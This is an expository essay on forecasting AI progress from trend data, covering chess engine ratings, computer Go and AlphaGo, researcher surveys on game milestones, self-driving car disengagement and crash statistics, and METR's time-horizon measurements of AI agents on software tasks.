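The top rating on the Swedish list was 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. A year later it was 3581, held by Leela Chess Zero, the first program the association had tested with a graphics card (SSDF, 2021). The top rating was 3591 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) and fell to 3575 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022). It reached 3610 in May 2023, when a newer Leela became the first program on the list to pass 3600. From July 2020 to May 2023, the top rating rose 52 points, or about 18 a year.

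Felten was right that growth would slow. Soon after he wrote, it fell to about a third of its earlier pace, even with the help of a graphics card. But it didn't stop, and the record passed his ceiling, though only by ten points and after only 297 games.

Other lists give much higher ratings. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish reached 3707 in the ratings of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Each list sets its own zero, so this doesn't refute an estimate of 3600, and ratings from different lists don't belong on one curve. Pohl (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3875 in his tests and calls his unit "Celo" because no human games anchor it. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same program at 3829 in one variant of chess with altered starting positions and 4093 in another.

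Rating differences within a list are still informative, and they show continued progress. On Pohl's fixed hardware, Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16, in June 2023, and version 19, in September 2026, or close to 30 a year. Its developers report a gain of up to 44 points for the latest version alone. In January 2020, their announcement of version 11 put it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier.

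Much of this progress is visible only because testers changed the starting positions. The best programs now draw most of their games from the normal starting position and other balanced positions. In the forum thread *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), Graham Banks, one of the testers behind the CCRL list, explains that ratings bunch together because deep search makes it hard for top programs to outplay one another. If the better of two programs wins 2 games in 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51 per cent, a 7-point Elo lead, however much better its analysis is. Pohl therefore starts games from positions that strongly favour White. In 39,000 such games, White won 14,231, Black won 41, and 63.4 per cent were drawn. A program can still gain points by winning more often with White and losing less often with Black.

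Correspondence chess shows what happens without this adjustment. Players may use any program and think for days over a move. In Wilhelm Steinitz's 1886 title match, 75 per cent of the games had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The column counted only one ordinary win in the 120 games of the 2020–22 correspondence world final, after excluding a clerical slip and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws, 10 wins and ten people sharing the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one player.

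In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) dates the collapse in winning chances to the arrival of neural-network programs. In 2017 he could still beat strong opponents by preparing new moves that their programs had overlooked. He won the 2020–22 final, but one of his two wins came from the clerical slip.

The ordinary game has thus come close to saturation, where scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates the systems. The programs are still improving, but the improvement no longer affects who wins. A forecaster who looked only at the ratings in 2018 would have seen a straight line. Felten predicted the slowdown because he asked what the ratings measured and how high they could go.

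### Go before AlphaGo

Go players measure the gap in strength between two players by the number of extra stones the weaker one needs on the board at the start for an even game. According to Grace, programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades up to 2013, though the pace was uneven over short periods. In an annual challenge against strong young players in Taiwan's Ing Cup competition, the handicap at which a program could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not change during a separate three-year period.

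In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won a match against an 11-year-old after receiving an 11-stone handicap. That summer, a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. His remark was hardly an extrapolation, though commentators often cite it as a failed one. At an improvement of one stone a year, a program would have caught up with the child in 2008. If the world's best players were three or four stones stronger than the child, programs would have caught up with them in about 2012. Programs actually did so in 2016, about four years later than this extrapolation from the public record would have predicted and at least eighty years earlier than Hut's intuitive estimate.

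The better-known expert forecast came from Rémi Coulom, author of the program Crazy Stone. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a professional of the highest rank, with a four-stone handicap. Coulom told *Wired* that spring that beating a top player on even terms might take ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. Extending the trend of one stone a year from that match gives 2018, or a year or two later for the very best players, which was again closer to the actual date than the expert's forecast. Coulom knew how programs worked and may have expected the last stones of handicap to be the hardest to eliminate.

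In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In DeepMind's earlier tests against older programs, AlphaGo running on a single computer won 494 of 495 even games, and it still won 77 per cent of games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program a four-stone handicap. Its lead over the previous best program was therefore more than four stones, or more than four years of progress at the old rate.

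Measured in years of progress, that first step was about as large as the one in chess in 2008. It attracted far more attention because it took programs past the best humans, whereas Rybka had already passed them. Progress slowed again afterwards in chess, but not in Go. On DeepMind's Elo scale for Go, the approximate ratings were 1,930 for Crazy Stone, 3,140 for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 3,740 for the one that beat Lee, and 4,860 for the version that beat a series of top professionals online around the start of 2017. Games between closely related programs may exaggerate such differences, but not by enough to bring the actual pace down to one stone a year.

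### Hardware, effort or a better method

Slate Star Codex calls AlphaGo a big leap after a long period of gradual gains. Some people doubt that there was much of a leap, given the resources behind it. One of the blog's readers pointed out that AlphaGo ran on about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics processors, while a phone could run a chess program able to beat the world champion. Earlier Go programs had far fewer resources. According to Grace, individuals or pairs had written most of the leading programs in 2013, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and small university groups had written the rest. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo had twenty authors, and the team could use Google's computers.

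DeepMind's published tests allow a rough estimate of how much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from hardware and how much from the program itself. The large distributed version was only about 250 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors. The single machine was about 960 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors. Grace cites experiments in which each doubling of hardware added around 100 points to a Go program, with diminishing returns. At that rate, 960 points would take nearly ten doublings, or hardware almost 800 times as powerful. Even if each graphics processor did the work of thirty ordinary ones, AlphaGo's single machine had only about nine times Crazy Stone's computing power, which would add a little over 300 points, so most of the lead must have come from the program.

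In the same tests, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone shrank to about 250 points when it ran on one graphics processor instead of eight, which favours the sceptics. The new method needed enough of the right hardware to give a large advantage, so the effects of the method and the hardware can't simply be added together.

Older programs chose moves mainly by playing out thousands of partly random games from the current position and counting the wins. AlphaGo kept that search but guided it with two neural networks, one that proposed promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. A large budget mattered most for training these networks, which took several weeks on dozens of graphics processors. Another of the blog's readers disputed that AlphaGo's strength was just brute force, noting that the version that beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017 ran on one machine. That version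 was also far stronger than the distributed version of 2015, so within two years better methods had made most of the hardware used during play unnecessary.

The evidence supports a real break in the Go trend, driven by a new method that a well-funded team developed quickly. It is unclear how much a small team could have achieved with the same idea. Separating the effect of the method from that of the team's resources matters less to a forecaster, because the Go curve plotted strength against calendar time. Extrapolating such a curve works only while money, staff and methods change at their usual pace. If any of them suddenly changes faster, the predicted date will be wrong.

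### Dates for video games

Video games offered a wider range of tests, so forecasts about several of them could be checked at once. In 2016, the year of the match against Lee, Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, eight of which involve games. She put the same questions to a new group in 2022. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the researchers' median dates with what had happened by 2023.

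| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Outcome by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Reached in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not reached |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2021 | 2027 | Not reached |
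| Beat the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games | 2024 | 2032 | Not reached |
| Beat the best Atari players without game-specific knowledge | 2026 | 2027 | Not reached |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Not reached |
| Explain an AI's choice of moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | Reached in 2022 |

Across all 32 milestones, the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were too early six times and too late six times, which Alexander finds astonishingly good. They did worse on games. Four of their dates for games had passed by the end of 2021, and only the one for poker was right. The worst miss of the whole survey was Angry Birds, which they had been 90 per cent sure machines would win by then. Several language and programming milestones came years earlier than predicted. Having just watched AlphaGo win, the researchers may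 have expected machines to keep mastering games at the same rate, when much of the field's effort was about to go elsewhere.

The 2022 answers seem to reflect a habit of placing milestones several years away more than a forecast of when AI would reach them. AI had reached the poker milestone three years before the survey, but the median respondent still expected it in 2027. For two of the milestones, the Atari test with 20 minutes of training and the randomly chosen game, the predicted date moved exactly six years later in the six years between the surveys. Alexander suggests that people say a problem is six years away to mean that it is hard but not impossible, whatever year it is.

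The outcomes also depend on which humans the AI is compared with. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active StarCraft II players in 2019 but hadn't beaten the very best, so the milestone remained unmet. Atari games have the same problem. In 2015 DeepMind's first widely known Atari system, DQN, reached at least 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score in 29 of 49 games. Its successor Agent57 beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a larger set in 2020. That standard also came from testers, and record-holders score far higher in many of the games, so a curve of Atari scores reaches "human level" in 2020 only if the testers set that level.

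Scores also don't show how much practice a system needs. DQN played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human testers had about two hours. In 2021 Florian Dorner used published training curves to compare how much play different algorithms needed to reach the same score. On Atari, the amount needed had halved every 10 to 18 months.

Late in 2021, a system called EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with one five-hundredth of the data, or about two hours of play. A factor of 500 is about nine doublings, and the two systems were published 80 months apart, so efficiency had doubled about every nine months, slightly faster than the quick end of Dorner's range. Dorner's trend was a better guide than the survey, in which researchers pushed their date for fast learning on Atari back to 2027 when asked again in 2022. However, the survey asked about learning from 20 minutes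 of play, a sixth of what EfficientZero used.

General-purpose language models have since played games they were not built for. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges that mark progress through the 1996 game Pokémon Red, where earlier versions had barely left the starting town. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, in about 800 hours, compared with a few dozen for a typical person. A second run took about half as long. These results make a poor progress curve because the two models had different aids. An independent developer had given Gemini extra software that turned the game's state into text and kept a map. Nobody can tell how much of the difference between three badges and a finished game came from the model.

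### A good date and a broken trend

Chess forecasters in 1989 and Go forecasters in 2014 each had about three decades of fairly steady gains to extrapolate. In both games, hardware had supplied about half of the progress, and the trend put programs a few years from matching the best humans. The chess trend predicted the champion's defeat to within a year. The Go trend gave a date two to four years too late, even though the defeat was only two years away, and it did not predict that programs would soon gain more in eighteen months than in the previous ten years.

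Kurzweil's chess forecast was close partly because of luck. Chess also had a jump equal to four years of progress, with Deep Rybka 3, but it came eleven years after Deep Blue, when no famous forecast depended on it. If a program like Deep Rybka 3 had arrived in 1992, Kurzweil's date would have been several years too late.

The sign that computer Go was about to change came in December 2014, when a team that included DeepMind researchers published a neural network that chose its moves without any search and still beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 97 per cent of games. A chart of the best rating by year would not have shown this network, because it was no stronger than the best programs of the day.

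## Self-driving cars: why a falling failure rate gave no reliable date

A mistake by a self-driving car can kill someone, while a chess program that blunders only loses a game and can play another. To predict when cars will drive themselves, a forecaster therefore has to know how often a system fails, which is harder to measure than how well it usually drives.

The first public measure was distance. In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a robot vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry stopped after 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The best distance had grown eighteenfold in 19 months, doubling every four and a half months. American drivers travel about 92 million miles for each road death. If the doubling had continued at the same rate, robot vehicles would have been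 covering that distance without a breakdown by early 2013.

Two data points are hardly a trend, but more desert races wouldn't have improved the forecast much. The courses had no pedestrians, traffic lights or ordinary traffic, and the organisers gave each team the route as a list of coordinates. No vehicle could score more than the length of the course, even if it could have driven further.

### Miles per disengagement

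Forecasters tracked the next decade's progress mostly through data from California. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every year how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged, meaning that the system handed control to the human safety driver or the driver took over. Claims Journal (2020) calls the reports a "selective snapshot", but also the only standardised measure available to the American public.

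Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, led the field for years. The table shows their rounded average miles per disengagement for reporting years ending in November.

| Year | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,100 | 55 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,250 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 |
| 2021 | 7,900 | 41,700 |
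| 2022 | 17,100 | 95,900 |
| 2023 | 17,300 | none reported |

Cruise's cars disengaged about 18 times per 1,000 miles in 2016. In 2017 the rate fell to 0.8, Claims Journal (2018) reported. The company had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of 2020, according to The Robot Report. The distance its cars drove between disengagements rose 77-fold from 2017 to 2022, equivalent to a doubling every nine or ten months.

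Waymo's curve looked nearly as good at first. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, and by 2020 its cars were driving more than five times as far between disengagements as in 2017. Another gain of that size by 2023 would have brought the distance to about 160,000 miles. The Robot Report gives the actual 2023 distance as 17,311 miles, about a ninth of that.

Waymo's reported failure rate rose in 2021, when the company introduced a new vehicle and did more of its testing in San Francisco. "Not all miles are equal," the analyst James Jeffs commented in a post covered by Inside Autonomous Vehicles. Waymo had made a similar argument about its 2018 results. In a passage reproduced in The Robot Report, it explained that it looks for places that will challenge its cars, and that disengagements there are useful because each one exposes a problem to fix. A company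 can therefore improve its figure by staying on easy roads. In August 2023, Waymo won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, even though its reported failure rate was well above that of 2020.

Companies also decide which disengagements to count. If a safety driver takes over when the car might have managed alone, some companies report it and others don't. In 2019 Apple reported a disengagement about every 118 miles, and the start-up Zoox reported one about every 1,700. In 2023 Zoox reported one every 177,602 miles, ten times Waymo's distance, though Waymo had a larger and more varied service area. In *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things and some disengagements matter far more than others.

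The reports leave out private roads, other states and simulation, as Movemnt notes. They also cover only cars on testing permits. Test mileage in the state fell by half in 2024, to about 4.5 million miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), while Waymo's commercial service was growing fast. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

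Safety drivers also make test results hard to interpret. Between September 2014 and November 2018, safety drivers in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3.67 million miles, or one every 23 miles across all companies. Some of those takeovers prevented crashes and others were unnecessary, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. Because trained safety drivers prevent some crashes, they are also partly responsible for a low crash rate during testing.

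### What Cruise's curve missed

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

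Cruise had just had its best years by the state's measure. In 2022 its cars went more than five times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, and it reported no disengagements for 2023. Even taken at face value, the 2022 figure rested on only nine disengagements in 863,000 miles. If disengagements happen at random, that count is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles between them.

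A larger sample wouldn't have revealed the problem that hurt the pedestrian. A disengagement ends when a person takes control, so the count doesn't show what a car does after a collision when no one is there to stop it. The count also omits remote assistance, which Cruise's chief executive acknowledged in November 2023 that its cars were receiving 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The suspension was also partly about the company's candour with regulators, which driving statistics don't measure.

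### Tesla's rate of improvement

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner must supervise it. California's reports exclude such systems, so the best public data come from volunteers who log their trips and mark the interventions they consider critical to safety. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used data from the volunteer site Tesla FSD Tracker to estimate how fast the system was improving.

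METR took the average distance between disengagements for each software version, left out versions with few miles, and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on highways. Driving for an hour without a disengagement then counts as completing an hour-long task. If a system fails at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, its chance of driving t minutes without a failure is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. For example, a car that averages 1,000 miles, or 25 hours, between disengagements has a 50 per cent time horizon of about 17 hours.

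The result was about one doubling every 20 months. METR found doubling times of two to six months in software and reasoning tests.

The assumed speeds and the factor of 0.69 don't affect the growth rate, since they multiply every version's result by the same amount. The volunteers' behaviour could affect it. METR notes that they may use the system only where they know it works. If growing trust leads them to try harder roads, the data will understate progress, and if it makes them slower to intervene, the data will overstate it. METR thinks the lack of data from Waymo is a bigger weakness. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary figures, so the estimate covers one supervised consumer product rather than the best self-driving system of the day.

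At 0.6 doublings a year, a tenfold cut in failures takes log₂10 / 0.6, or about 5.5 years. A thousandfold cut takes 16.6.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the same process in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He calls it a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, a system that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Karpathy says every nine takes the same amount of work. Each added nine cuts failures tenfold, so the failure rate falls exponentially with steady work, but the system may still be many years from the rate it needs.

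Karpathy recalls that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, though he isn't sure of the number. That would be 1.3 to 2 doublings a year, at least twice the rate METR estimates, which would add less than one nine in five years.

His view of demonstrations comes from a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, given by a friend at the company that became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he concluded that the technology was very close. A short ride is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails on average once every 15 miles will complete a 10-mile trip without a failure about half the time. Such a car would need nearly seven more nines of reliability to match the human rate of fatal crashes.

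The required number of nines depends on the standard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives American drivers' rates per 100 million miles as 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths. The table shows how long a system that now fails once every 1,000 miles would take to match each rate at METR's pace for Tesla and at double that pace.

| Standard | Miles between failures | Years at 0.6 doublings a year | Years at 1.2 doublings a year |
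|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times better than now | 10,000 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Human rate of reported crashes | 526,000 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Human rate of reported injuries | 1.3 million | 17.2 | 8.6 |
| Human rate of deaths | 92 million | 27.5 | 13.7 |

Doubling the pace of improvement halves the wait, while choosing the hardest standard instead of the easiest makes it five times as long. In the puzzle example, doubling the threshold delayed the date by only a year. But the plausible standards for self-driving cars differ by a factor of thousands, and at Tesla's pace each doubling takes 20 months.

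Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. If one in a hundred would have, a car that disengages every 1,000 miles would crash once every 100,000 miles if no driver took over, and it would reach the human crash rate 11 years sooner than the table implies. If the share were one in ten, it would get there 5.5 years sooner. Companies can estimate this share by analysing each incident, but the published averages don't include it, so an outsider who knew the slope exactly could still get the date wrong by a decade.

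Whether other kinds of AI will take as long to become reliable enough for use depends on how much harm their mistakes can do. Karpathy thinks much production software resembles driving, because one error can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel objected that self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. He suggested that moving AI into a new field may therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the newer models provide without extra work, but he agreed that purely digital work should change much faster than physical work.

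### How many miles would prove it

A company also needs evidence that its cars have reached the required standard. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take. If a car has probability R of getting through any given mile without a failure, its chance of getting through n miles is R^n. To show with confidence C that the car is at least that reliable, a tester needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

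miles without a failure. For the human death rate, R is 0.9999999891, and 95 per cent confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the best case. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars' safety this way before putting them on sale.

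*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution in such estimates, because it is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection applies to RAND's figures in the billions of miles, but not to the 275 million, which comes directly from the formula above. Showing that self-driving cars match the human rate of less severe outcomes would take much less driving. For reported injuries, it would take about 4 million miles without an injury.

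Self-driving cars become harder to assess as they improve. A car that fails every 100 miles produces plenty of data in a week, but one that kills somebody every 100 million miles produces almost none until it is part of a very large fleet.

### Forecasts with dates

Companies and commentators did name dates, often in public and with confidence.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
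| General Motors and Cruise, 2017 | A large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022, in part of San Francisco |
| Roboticist Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day by about 2022 | Somewhat over 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
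| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Waymo, December 2025 | A million rides a week by the end of 2026 | "Over half a million" a week in mid-November 2026 |

The companies all predicted dates that were too early, Brin by three years and Musk by much more. They had an incentive to be optimistic, since a near date attracts investors and engineers. Brooks, who expected slow progress, predicted a date at least eight years too late, unless we exclude cars that can call on remote staff for help.

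None of these forecasters published a fitted curve, though one might have helped with the most recent forecast. Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Waymo's weekly paid rides had grown from 250,000 in April 2025 to more than 400,000 in early February 2026, or about 5 per cent a month. At that rate they would reach about 680,000 by the end of December. Reaching a million would take growth of 8 or 9 per cent a month. Rides are much easier to extrapolate than safety because they have a clear unit and anyone can count them.

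### Driverless service in late 2026

Still, the optimists were right that driverless taxis would come. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026. In late March Waymo announced that it was providing half a million paid rides a week, and it has since given no higher figure than "over half a million". But its driverless mileage kept rising, from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million by late November, according to FutureSearch.

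The growth in miles driven overstates the growth in use. State data for September show a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California, but nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo also appears to lose money. The Alphabet division that includes it had an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $372 million. Karpathy expected the economics to be slow and difficult to work out. He also suspected that remote staff do more than passengers realise, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

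When a car has no safety driver, the natural measure of safety is crashes per million miles. Waymo (2026) reports 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. This comparison is the company's own and depends on which human drivers and roads it uses as the benchmark. But an advantage that large over that many miles is unlikely to be chance, and it is far better evidence than any count of disengagements. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports newer company figures in which the advantage holds as the fleet grows.

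Waymo has also passed the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. Its total went above 300 million autonomous miles in October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*), and at 6 million miles a week its fleet covers another 275 million in about 46 weeks. Kalra and Paddock were right that no company would drive that far before launching a service, and Waymo drove most of those miles with its service already running.

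The mileage alone doesn't prove that Waymo's cars match the human death rate, because RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who caused the crash. If one death is counted, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and if two are counted, about 578 million. The calculation also assumes an unchanging driver on typical American roads, whereas Waymo keeps updating its software and chooses where its cars go.

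That choice of roads became an issue again in November 2026, when California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The DMV called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. A crash rate averaged over all of Waymo's driving would barely reflect this fault, because freeway work zones account for very few of its miles and a car can enter one without hitting anything.

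## Task length: the benchmark curve most used today

Human and machine drivers can be compared by crashes per mile because both cover miles, but office work has no such common unit. METR therefore rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each AI system by the length of task it completes half the time. METR's chart of these lengths, called time horizons, has become the best-known progress curve in AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite writers who compare it to Moore's law, the decades of exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

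### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to get a thirtyfold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies. Software can score every task.

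METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if two people succeed in 20 and 80 minutes, the length is 40 minutes (the square root of 20 × 80). Failed attempts don't count, though people failed almost half the time on tasks longer than a minute. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

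AI agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The equation resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that difficulty is based on how long people take rather than on the AI systems' own scores.

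Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Human time (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 17 | 85% | 85.3% |
| 16 | 4 | 13 | 65% | 64.2% |
| 64 | 6 | 7 | 35% | 35.8% |
| 256 | 8 | 3 | 15% | 14.7% |

Logistic regression finds the h and β that make these results most probable, which are 32 minutes and 0.585. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the t at which β(log₂h − log₂t) equals ln 4, or 1.386. So log₂t is 5 − 1.386/0.585 = 2.63, and t is 6.2 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The gap is similar for METR's agents, whose average β is roughly 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

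In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that the 80% horizon isn't an independent estimate, because a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the data separately. Suppose a new version of the agent succeeds in 7 of the 20 runs at 256 minutes, up from 3, and does as well as before on all shorter tasks. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon from 32 to 48 minutes but lowers the 80% horizon from 6.2 minutes to about 4.5, even though the agent hasn't got worse at any task length.

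A model's chance of success also varies from task to task at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This spread affects the shape of the curve. If an agent ran the same risk of failure in every minute of work, as METR assumed for Tesla's cars, its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon (0.32h). The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a model like this for software tasks. In METR's data, the 80% horizon is closer to a fifth of the 50% horizon, probably because agents always fail some short tasks but find some long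 ones easy.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works on its own. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

### Doubling times since 2025

In March 2025 METR announced that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

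To see what had improved, they read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16. Since o1 succeeded at more tasks, its failures were on harder ones.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set in January 2026, adding 73 tasks and removing 15 for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The new tasks made recent growth look faster, because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The late-2023 GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

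| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row matches partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing.

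The revised set soon ran short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates noticeably. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older models. In May it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

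METR needed harder tasks, and it published results on them in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, had estimated a similar growth rate and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November results show no slowdown yet. They don't show further acceleration either, since 3.6 months is about 110 days, somewhat longer than the 89 days in the table.

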